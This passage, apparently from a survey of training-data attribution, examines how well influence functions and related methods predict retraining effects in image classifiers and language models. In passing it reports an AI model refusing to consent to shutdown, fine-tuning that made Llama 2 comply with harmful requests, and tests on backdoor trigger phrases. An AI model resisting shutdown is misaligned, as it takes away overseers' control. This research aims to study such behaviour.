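| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

With 40 pairs, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be due to chance. By that standard, the scores for ResNet-50 were detectably correlated with the retraining results in only one of the four tests.

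The correlation was higher for the high-loss image in seven of the nine comparisons, probably because the test gradient is large when a model is badly wrong. A small shift in the parameters would then change the loss measurably. Koh and Liang also used a misclassified digit. Tests on such images may therefore make the scores look more accurate than they are for the confident, correct outputs that users see most often.

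Even among high-loss test images, the rank correlation for the small convolutional network on MNIST ranged from 0.38 to 0.92. It also dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues removed training images from the 30th percentile of the scores instead of the top. This drop matters less for an explanation that shows only the top-scoring training images.

The advice to use weight decay has weaker support than the Iris result suggests. On the high-loss CIFAR-10 image, VGG13 and ResNet-18 had higher correlations without weight decay (0.73 and 0.69) than with it (0.63 and 0.42). Each figure comes from a single test image, so differences of this size may not mean much.

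The last test was on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, picked two test photographs at random and removed each of the 50 most influential training photographs in turn, retraining for two more passes through the data each time. Both correlations were below 0.15. But in a control run, two more passes without removing anything lowered the loss on one test photograph by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. The effect of one photograph in 1.2 million would be very hard to detect against changes of that size, so the result casts as much doubt on the retraining procedure as on the scores. The change caused by extra training alone is an example of what Bae and colleagues later called the non-convergence gap.

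In an appendix, Basu and colleagues looked at whether the most influential training images would seem reasonable to a person. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of an airplane, all of the top five were airplanes. For a bird, two of the five were not birds, and deer were among the top examples. They concluded that these explanations are sometimes plausible and sometimes not, and that approximation errors can make them unfaithful. A person who sees the deer can't tell whether they appear because of an approximation error or because they really helped the network recognise birds, as photographs of dogs helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish.

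### A dispute over the procedure

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that the validation procedure may have caused much of the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size, with different random starting points, and found that neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect on the correlation. They attribute the earlier trend to a lack of repetition.

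The replication is not exact, however, because it computed influence only for the last layer's parameters and retrained only that layer. With the other layers frozen, an ordinary classifier reduces to something close to logistic regression, where the formula already works well, so it would be less surprising if depth made no difference. The replication's results for larger networks also agree with those of Basu and colleagues. Over ten repetitions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and it fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

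They make two criticisms of the procedure itself. One is that rank correlation can hide large errors. They show two sets of estimates that each have a correlation of about 0.85 with the true changes, although one is close to those changes apart from scale and the other is far from them. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the size of a score, but less serious for an explanation that only displays the top five examples.

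Epifano and colleagues also criticize retraining from the trained parameters, which Koh and Liang and Basu and colleagues both used because it takes less compute than retraining from scratch. Basu and colleagues had found that the two procedures gave similar correlations. But when Epifano and colleagues plotted the test loss during retraining, it settled smoothly for Iris and fluctuated for MNIST, as though the network had left the minimum it started from. When the loss fluctuates, the measured change depends partly on when retraining stops. The cold-start and warm-start results of Bae and colleagues also suggest that retraining from the trained parameters is unreliable for larger networks.

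Epifano and colleagues conclude that, because the validation is flawed, they have no evidence that explanations from influence functions are inaccurate or unfaithful. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on the explanations, because invalid tests can't show that the scores for large networks are accurate either.

### Removing groups

If the effect of one example is too small to measure, researchers can remove many at once. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* describes the largest early test of this approach, which used logistic regression on five data sets. The researchers tried to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible by choosing groups they expected to change the model a lot, such as examples with shared features, clusters of similar examples, or examples that all had high influence on the same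 test point. They made 1,700 groups per data set, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted effects were often much too small.

Influence functions can rank the effects of removing different groups correctly even when they get the sizes of those effects wrong, as a calculation with averages shows. Suppose a model estimates the mean m of its training numbers, as in the four-number example, and we remove a fraction α of them whose own mean is g. The true shift is α(m − g)/(1 − α), while the influence function predicts α(m − g), which is 1 − α times the true shift. If we remove a quarter of the numbers, the prediction is a quarter too small. Since this factor is the same for all groups of the same size, the predicted order among them is correct.

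For logistic regression, the factor varies between groups because each group contributes differently to the curvature of the loss. Recomputing the Hessian without the removed group gave estimates close to the actual effects on most of the data sets, but it requires a new matrix inversion for every group. However, the formula did not reliably underestimate the change when removing a group lowered the test loss, just as it overestimated the benefit of deleting the 5.

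These results do not carry over easily to neural networks. In preliminary tests by Basu and colleagues, the correlations for group removal ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 for a ResNet-18 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100.

In *From Behavior to Provenance* (October 2026), Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues got somewhat better results for a neural network, and also tested whether the influential examples look like the right ones. They studied a tabular foundation model, a network trained on many small tables so that it can classify the rows of a new table from a few labelled ones. They generated 5,000 artificial training tasks and recorded each task's provenance, meaning how they had made it, including whether it contained missing values or a shortcut (a spurious signal). They then scored the tasks with several methods, removed some, and retrained from scratch with the same number of training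 steps.

The test measured performance on 22 real data sets by ROC-AUC, roughly the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence-function scores lowered ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs, and removing the lowest-scoring 5% raised it by 0.003. The highest-scoring tasks therefore seem to have mattered more than most, though the 0.013 drop was small and removing the top 10% did not cause a larger one.

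Bouadi and colleagues then looked at training tasks that contained shortcuts. Such tasks should be common among those scored as most influential on performance under a shortcut. They were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as in the whole training set, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions, so TracIn gave the more plausible list by that measure. But when the researchers compared removing the highest-scoring shortcut tasks with removing random shortcut tasks, the effects differed by about 0.03 for influence functions and 0.023 for TracIn. They conclude that a method that is better at finding tasks with the right provenance is not necessarily better at finding tasks whose removal changes the model.

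The distinction is sound, but the evidence for the reversal is weak, because the difference between the two methods is less than 0.01, not much larger than the variation between random removals. The similarity baseline gives clearer support for testing by removal. It selected tasks by how the model represented them internally, and removing its top 10% did less damage than removing a random 10%.

### Randomness in training

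K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much influence scores vary from one training run to another. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images. They then scored every training image for each of 200 test images, and compared the scores from pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, the order of the data or the batch size (the number of images per training step). The rank correlations were:

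| Method | Different start | Different order | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first row matters most because researchers judge the other methods against leave-one-out retraining. K and Søgaard retrained each network from the same starting parameters without one training image, so they measured the image's effect directly instead of estimating it. Even so, an image's effect in one network had almost no relation to its effect in another. When two networks differed only in their starting parameters, the top tenths of their leave-one-out rankings overlapped by about 19%, compared with 10% by chance.

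The task was very easy, which may exaggerate the problem. When a network classifies almost every digit correctly and has a thousand similar ones to learn from, removing one hardly matters, and the ranking may be mostly noise. The high correlations in the lower rows also don't establish accuracy, because a method that compared only the pixels of two images would give the same scores for every network and so have a correlation of 1. K and Søgaard found that representer points, one of the most stable methods, was among the worst at finding training examples that an attacker had planted. They recommend averaging scores over several training runs.

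Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested how often the effect of one training example can be distinguished from the randomness of training. They used very small training sets, with 150 digits from three MNIST classes or 500 CIFAR-10 images, so that they could test every pair of training and test images. For each training image, they compared 50 sets of parameters from training with the image to 50 from training without it. Each group of 50 came from the last five checkpoints of ten runs. For every pair, they calculated a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training image had no effect.

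For leave-one-out retraining with random starting parameters, the average p-value was 0.33 on MNIST and 0.69 on CIFAR-10. When only the order of the data varied, it was 0.03 and 0.49. In a well-calibrated test, p-values average 0.5 when there is no effect, so the typical effect on CIFAR-10 was undetectable, even though each image made up 1/500 of the training set, a far larger share than in a normal training set. Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with a consistent effect and recommend trusting the scores only for such pairs, but a developer generally has to train several networks to identify them.

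Mlodozeniec and colleagues are more optimistic, regarding leave-one-out retraining as noisy but valid. They show that common attribution methods can closely approximate how removing training data changes the distribution of retrained networks. However, confirming such a change by retraining can take a very large number of runs. Suppose that the test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation 100 times the average effect of one example. For the effect to be twice its standard error, a researcher would need about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it.

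The average prediction also doesn't show how much retrained networks differ from one another. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions of retrained networks vary much more. A ranking by average effect would underrate this data point. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find training examples whose removal would reduce the variation between networks, and retraining confirmed that it did. The usual LDS does not measure whether a method can do this, because it compares only averages.

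Randomness matters less when the output being explained is an average than when it is a single output. Bouadi and colleagues scored tasks by their influence on average performance over 22 data sets, and the scores from different seeds and checkpoints had rank correlations above 0.8.

### Which errors better methods remove

Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two sources of failure with a standard identity. Suppose f is the test loss after training on a changed data set, which varies from run to run, and f̂ is the predicted loss. Then

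E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

A better attribution method can reduce the first term, but no method can reduce the second using the data alone, because that variation comes from random choices made during training.

Their own method, MAGIC, removes the second term by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the same data set always produces the same network. It then predicts how this particular training run would have ended with different data. To do this, it gives every training example a weight and calculates exactly how the final test loss responds to a tiny change in each weight. The calculation works backwards through the training run. At each step it reloads the saved state of the network, works out how the examples used in that step affected the final loss, and carries the derivative back to the step before. MAGIC doesn't require a converged network,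 an inverse Hessian or damping.

The MAGIC paper trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, removed random 1% subsets and retrained. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while the two baselines, TRAK and EK-FAC (an influence-function method with an approximate Hessian), reached only about 0.25. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close in size to the actual ones, while the baselines' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

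Some of the improvement comes from predicting the outcome of a single training run instead of an average over many. TRAK, for example, averages over several networks and can't predict the quirks of one run, so it would probably do better against an average of many retrained networks. But the result shows that a straight-line estimate can work very well for a neural network when the derivative is exact, so weak correlations in earlier tests don't prove that neural networks are too irregular for this kind of estimate.

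This success depends on how developers train the network. MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights must not change the derivative wildly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

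Deng and colleagues examined the remaining estimation errors in more detail in May 2026. They removed each example from only one training step, and distinguish errors from a mismatch between the formula and the actual training procedure, errors from approximation, and errors from the computer itself, such as rounding. The largest mismatch was the assumption of plain gradient descent for networks trained with AdamW. Besides the convolutional network on MNIST, they tested a fully connected network and two language models, GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The rank correlations with retraining were:

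| Model | Learning rate | Assuming gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every case, but the correlation for the fully connected network at the higher learning rate was still only about 0.2. Deng and colleagues replayed the same run each time, so random differences between runs can't explain this. When they broke down the error for the fully connected network, rounding and similar effects were small, and almost all the remaining error came from the straight-line estimate of how the parameters would change. They also derived a formula that estimates this error for each training example without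 retraining. On MNIST, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error, so a developer could use them to flag the least reliable scores.

MAGIC did very well even though it also relies on a straight-line estimate. The smoother training procedures probably account for much of the difference, and the tests also removed different things.

These experiments suggest that many of the early failures were estimation errors. An inaccurate Hessian, a formula for the wrong optimiser and the assumption that the network has converged all lower the correlation. Developers who have the full training record can now avoid these errors, but doing so for many outputs takes a lot of computation. MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the network, and has to repeat the calculation for every test example. Someone who has only the finished model can't use it.

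Even exact derivatives predict the effects of large deletions less accurately. MAGIC's LDS declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%, because the loss no longer changed linearly. An accurate score for each image therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction for a large group.

An explanation can depend on chance even when its scores are exact. K and Søgaard measured exact leave-one-out effects for each training run, and the effects had almost nothing in common between runs. Smoother training may make them more consistent. Otherwise, two developers could train the same kind of network on the same photographs, each get an accurate list of the images that most affected an output, and find few images on both lists.

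## Tests on large language models

Researchers can retrain a small image classifier hundreds of times to check a list of influential examples, but training a large language model costs so much that developers rarely repeat it just to check an explanation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 hours of GPU time to check its influence scores by retraining. Its training sets had at most about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while developers train large models on billions or trillions.

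Researchers therefore use four substitutes. Some compare the scores with the PBRF, which requires only further training of the finished model. Others train the finished model for one extra step on a high-scoring passage and measure whether the output becomes more probable. A third option is to retrain much smaller language models. The fourth is to teach a model new facts by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small data set, and then check whether the scores identify the sentences that taught those facts.

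### Scores for models with billions of parameters

Grosse, Bae and colleagues made the formula practical to compute for large models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They used EK-FAC to score training text for four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC builds that part from two matrices of a million entries each, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Inverting these two matrices is enough to invert the large one. The method then re-estimates the curvature along each direction of the combined matrix. The result is only approximate, because the method treats the layers as unrelated and assumes that a layer's inputs are independent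 of its output gradients.

They tested these scores against the PBRF on the 810-million-parameter model and several small networks. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as a much slower iterative method, and better than plain products of gradients. They did not run this comparison on the larger models, and they state that they did not study how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. The test therefore supports EK-FAC as an approximation of the PBRF at 810 million parameters, but it does not show whether leaving a passage out of training would have changed the model's behavior.

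Their best-known finding is that the top passages become more abstract as models get larger. In one case, an AI assistant had refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared short strings with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. In another case, the request was to plan paperclip production, and one of the smallest model's top passages was just the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times.

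These lists look far more sensible for the largest model, which makes them more plausible, but no retraining experiment shows that they are also more faithful. Grosse and colleagues also generally left out high-scoring passages whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, and showed the highest-scoring of the remaining passages instead. They say it is unclear whether the omitted passages reflect an error in the algorithm or a real influence.

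Even the top passages had small estimated effects. A score of 0.1 means adding one more copy of the passage to the training data would make the whole output about 11% more probable. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage scored above 1 for any of the eight outputs they plotted. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the ten million passages they scored, or 100,000 passages, accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. A list of five passages therefore leaves out nearly all of those that contributed.

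### Planted facts and keyword search

When researchers plant facts in a model, they know in advance which sentences taught it those facts. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) looked for facts that the pretrained model mT5 could not complete. They took Wikipedia sentences that state those facts, blanked out a name in each, and fine-tuned the model until it had memorised the answers. They then had each method rank candidate sentences that always included the right ones along with distractors.

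BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, found the planted sentences more precisely than either TracIn or similarity in the model's internal representation, although it has no access to the model. It ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

Akyürek and colleagues point to two features of the test that favour BM25. The questions share many words with the Wikipedia sentences, and the model may have partly known some of the facts before fine-tuning. In that case, the planted sentences taught it little and produced only small gradients, a problem the researchers call saturation. To avoid both problems, they made up facts about 5,000 invented entities, each with several spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". The model-based methods were much more competitive on these facts, especially when the wording varied.

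Other tests also show how much results depend on wording. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's results became much worse after paraphrasing. When the query said that a company's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month, BM25's second result gave the figure as 95 million. TracIn missed sentences that stated the right fact in a differently constructed question. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 still beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

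BM25 would return the same list whether a model had learned the fact from those sentences or had never seen them. It therefore doesn't measure influence, and its success shows that the benchmark rewards finding statements of a fact. Planting does show that the sentences taught the fact as a group. But each question had 83 matching training examples on average, so each planted sentence may have almost no leave-one-out effect, as with many copies of one photograph.

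### Stating a fact and raising its probability

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured the two separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, they ranked training passages. Their own method, TrackStar, compares gradients after correcting for curvature and scaling every gradient to the same length.

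They used two measures. The first, mean reciprocal rank, is higher when a method places a passage stating the fact near the top of its ranking. A fact scores 1 if the first passage states it, 1/2 if the second is the first to do so, and so on. The second, which they call a tail-patch test, measures how much the probability of the correct answer changes when the finished model takes one training step on a single retrieved passage. They ran this test separately for each of the top ten passages and averaged the results.

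The search first covered 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then all of C4. The table below includes Gecko, a model that compares texts by meaning.

| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia: reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: change in probability | C4: reciprocal rank | C4: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
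| Annotations (sentences known to state the fact) | – | +0.52% | – | – |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages did at least twice as much to raise the probability that the model produced it. Even sentences annotated as stating the fact raised this probability less than TrackStar's passages did. So a passage that a reader would immediately accept as the source of an answer can have little measured effect, and one with a larger effect may not mention the fact at all.

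Many of the high-scoring passages that don't state the fact are still recognizably related to it. For the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a credit for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the answer about where Alemayehu Shumye died, it was a biography of an American professor whose first name is Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns from such passages which answers are common, or which names go with which countries, and relies on these associations when it hasn't learned the fact. Other passages had no visible connection. The top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and games, which Chang and colleagues treat as noise. A user who saw only the two lists could not use the scores to tell the related passages from the unrelated ones.

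The tail-patch test measures how sensitive the finished model is to a passage, not how much the passage contributed during training. If the model learned a common fact early, the sentences it learned the fact from may have small gradients by the end and so appear to have no effect. The low figure for the annotated sentences therefore doesn't show that they were unimportant in training.

The test also resembles the gradient methods that do well on it, because one training step changes an output's loss by roughly the gradient product that TracIn adds up. This is a reason to trust the test more for comparing gradient methods with one another than for comparing them with keyword search. But the resemblance doesn't guarantee a good result. When the gradients weren't scaled to equal length, the gradient product raised the probability on C4 by only 0.04% and tended to pick long, irrelevant passages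 with large gradients.

The mismatch may shrink as models improve. TrackStar ranked fact-stating passages higher for larger models and for models later in training, which fits the more meaningful lists that Grosse and colleagues found for larger models. But the mismatch remained at 8 billion parameters.

### A negative result

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) posed the most direct challenge. The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. They then tested two influence-function methods (LiSSA and DataInf), plain gradient products, and similarity between the model's internal representations of two texts. The table shows, for Llama 2, how often each method ranked an example of the expected kind as the most influential.

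| Test | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful and 20 benign examples | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 harmful and 230 benign examples | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Five emotions | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten ways of transforming a sentence | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of arithmetic problem | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
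| Five hidden trigger phrases | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

The test with harmful examples is the most convincing, because the researchers showed that those examples changed the model's behaviour. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on benign examples alone, and with 90.48% when the mix included 20 harmful examples. A method that almost never ranks one of those 20 first has failed to identify the cause. Picking at random would have succeeded 8% of the time, so a success rate of 0.1% suggests a systematic fault, perhaps a few benign examples with large gradients that topped nearly every list. Chang and colleagues found that scaling gradients to equal length, which the standard formula doesn't do, removes much of this problem.

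The tests with categories are weaker evidence. They assume that training sentences about joy must have the most influence on how a model handles another sentence about joy, which favours a method that looks for similar sentences. Li, Zhao and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning new models only on the examples each method selected. For emotions and sentence transformations, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced the best models. This shows that similar examples make good training data, but not that they had the most influence on the model trained on all the examples.

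One of their three explanations for the failure is that the models may not have converged, which is also a common problem for smaller networks. Another is that damping dominates the Hessian. When the Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, they argue, the damped inverse is close to a constant, and the formula reduces to a gradient product. That holds only if the damping is large compared with the curvature. With λ = 0.1, the inverse multiplies a gradient by 10 in a flat direction and by about 0.9 in a direction with curvature 1, and training gradients tend to lie in the curved directions. In these experiments the inverse-Hessian correction evidently did almost nothing, since LiSSA and the gradient product gave nearly identical results. When Grosse and colleagues got the correction to work, it improved the scores. The negative result therefore applies most clearly to the estimates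 used in these experiments.

The last explanation is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful and on benign data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data changed its safety. But an influence score also depends on the direction of the shift, so two shifts of the same size can have very different predicted effects.

### Predicting what a change in the data will do

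On a cautious view, these scores are good for suggesting hypotheses. One reason for caution is the gap between the PBRF and leave-one-out retraining. Another is that much of the early support came from lists that looked reasonable and from the detection of mislabelled examples. Neither shows that the scores can predict how a language model would behave after a change to its training data. A developer should therefore test a high score by changing the data and retraining before believing it.

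One hypothesis did lead to a successful prediction. Grosse and colleagues noticed that passages influenced the completion of "The first President of the United States was" only if the office came before the name. They then wrote passages about a fictional president, Zorald Pfaff. Passages that put his name first had much less influence, no more than one that left out the office altogether. This suggested that a model trained on "A is B" would not learn "B is A", and later training experiments confirmed it.

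Retraining small language models now gives more direct evidence. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia articles. They averaged five models for each half to reduce noise. The LDS was 0.39 for EK-FAC, 0.26 for TrackStar, 0.06 for gradient products and 0.01 for representation similarity. In a smaller task with 1,024 training examples, they compared training with and without each of 50 examples over 50 random seeds. Their own method's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects.

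So the scores contain information about retraining, though a rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the ranks. The order of the methods is also nearly the reverse of what Li, Zhao and colleagues found. Representation similarity, which was best at finding examples of the right category, barely predicted the outcome of retraining. The two tests also differ in scope, since the LDS depends on the estimates for all the training examples and the category test only on those at the top of the list. Even so, a method's success at finding examples that look right is a poor guide to whether its scores match retraining.

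Two studies of grammar suggest why training examples that did influence a model may look irrelevant. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model with all the sentences that had a certain property, such as reflexives like "himself", and one without them, to confirm that these sentences had taught the grammar. They then tested whether influence scores would find the sentences. Because an ordinary score reflects every word of "The boy hurt himself", they also subtracted the score for "The boy hurt herself" to isolate the grammar. Across models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, the highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the property, and the results varied with the grammatical phenomenon, the model size and the method.

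Some high-scoring sentences that a retrieval test would count as errors do help the model learn. For 15 grammatical phenomena, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* removed the most influential sentences among those that did not contain the phenomenon directly, then retrained the model. Accuracy fell further than after removing an equal number of random sentences. This finding also complicates a result that Sindlinger and colleagues cite for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. Some of the other documents may have been errors and others real influences, and only retraining could distinguish them.

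Other attempts to change behaviour through high-scoring examples have gone less well. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes recent findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering data in language models. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a 160-million-parameter model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxic outputs reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

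The document scores had mixed together toxic passages, stray tokens in harmless text, and common function words. When the researchers instead picked out about 2% of the tokens and penalised the model for learning them, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Tokens chosen with the small model also worked for models with up to a billion parameters. This is good evidence that the scores can locate something useful, but because penalising a token is a stronger intervention than leaving it out, it doesn't show that the model would have been less toxic if it had never seen those tokens.

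For larger models, the evidence still comes mostly from extra training steps. Li, Le and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 for one step on the eight top-scoring examples for each response, which raised the response's probability by 0.99% on average. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, a step on 48 examples raised it by 0.39%. They chose the step size by hand because they could not reproduce the original training conditions. They leave validation at the scale of full pretraining to future work.

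## Automatic tests of the examples that are shown

A user sees perhaps five training examples, while the LDS mostly reflects the estimates for the rest. A method can score well on the LDS and still show five near-copies of one photograph, or the same five photographs for hundreds of different outputs. Researchers have therefore devised tests of the examples that users see. Few of these tests involve retraining, and none involves human participants.

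### The same examples for many outputs

Influence functions tend to return the same training examples for many different test inputs. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, listed the five most supportive training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The 50,000 entries included only 4,869 different images. The classifier fitted these images badly, giving their labels an average probability of 0.511. For logistic regression on MNIST the average was 0.268, so the model misclassified many of the digits ranked as most supportive.

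The formula explains the pattern. An example's influence is the dot product of the test gradient and the parameter shift H⁻¹∇L(z, θ₀). The model has a high loss on an example that is mislabeled or very unusual, so that example's gradient and shift are usually long. A long shift has a sizeable component along almost any test gradient, even if most of it points elsewhere. An example that the model fits well produces a short shift, so it can rank highly only if that shift points in nearly the same direction as the test gradient.

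Suppose a model has two parameters and the test gradient is (1, 0). A mislabelled example has the shift (3, 10) and an ordinary one has the shift (1, 0.2). Their influences are 3 and 1, so the mislabelled example ranks first, although most of its shift is irrelevant to this test example. Barshan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the length of the shift:

relative influence = ∇L(t, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀) / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)‖.

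The scores become 0.29 and 0.98, and the ordinary example comes first. Ranking by this ratio is the same as ranking by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

The ratio comes from asking which example could change the test loss most if the parameters could move only a distance δ. Changing an example's weight by ε moves the parameters by ε times the length of its shift, so the largest permitted ε is δ divided by that length. Multiplying this ε by the example's influence on the test loss gives δ times the ratio. Another version limits the change in the model's predictions instead, and divides the influence by the square root of the example's influence on its own loss.

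With relative influence, the CIFAR-10 lists contained about 26,400 different images, and the classifier gave their labels an average probability above 0.9. For 100 MNIST test digits, Barshan and colleagues also removed the top example from the training set and retrained the logistic regression:

| Example removed | Change in test loss | Change in parameters | Change in losses on the training set |
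|---|---|---|---|
| Highest influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Highest relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The standard errors in the first column are about 0.0025, so the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. The examples chosen by relative influence affected the output about as much, and had roughly a tenth of the effect on everything else. This is good evidence for logistic regression, but the retraining was not repeated for the CIFAR-10 network.

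The correction discards the size of an example's effect. The four-number example has only one parameter, so every relative score is the same size. The 5 gets −1 and each of the 1s gets +1, even though deleting the 5 changes the test loss most.

Barshan and colleagues defend the correction mainly by its likely effect on users, arguing that unusual or misclassified examples do not inspire confidence in the model. But if a mislabelled photograph shaped the output, a faithful explanation would include it, and a user might be right to lose confidence. They partly accept this, since they recommend that a data scientist with a messy data set look at both lists.

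Barshan and colleagues' surname classifier correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. To explain this label, influence functions returned Russian names that the classifier had mistaken for Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai, while relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names ending in "kov". Most people would prefer the second list, but the researchers left a user study for later.

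### Examples of the right class

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, compared 14 ways of choosing examples for explanations of the form "this is a cat because similar images were cats". They proposed three minimal requirements:

- Model randomization: a trained network and a network with random parameters should give unrelated rankings. If the rankings agree, the method is ignoring what the network learned.
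- Identical class: the top training example should have the label that the model predicted for the test example.
- Identical subclass: the researchers merge the original classes at random into two large ones and train a model on those. The top example for a cat should still be a cat, even if frogs now share its class.

They ran the tests on six data sets of images, text and tables, with logistic regression and neural networks. Some of the average success rates were:

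| Method | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of last-layer representations | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |

Hanawa and colleagues concluded that only the cosine of gradients met all three requirements, and recommended it. They traced the poor results of influence functions and gradient products to the problem Barshan and colleagues had described. These methods kept selecting from the few training examples with extremely long gradients, regardless of class.

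The randomization test is easy to pass, since even a method that turned the network's parameters into an arbitrary ordering of the training set would pass it. The other two tests, as Hanawa and colleagues say, concern plausibility. The photographs of dogs in Koh and Liang's study would fail these tests, even though they helped the network recognise a fish.

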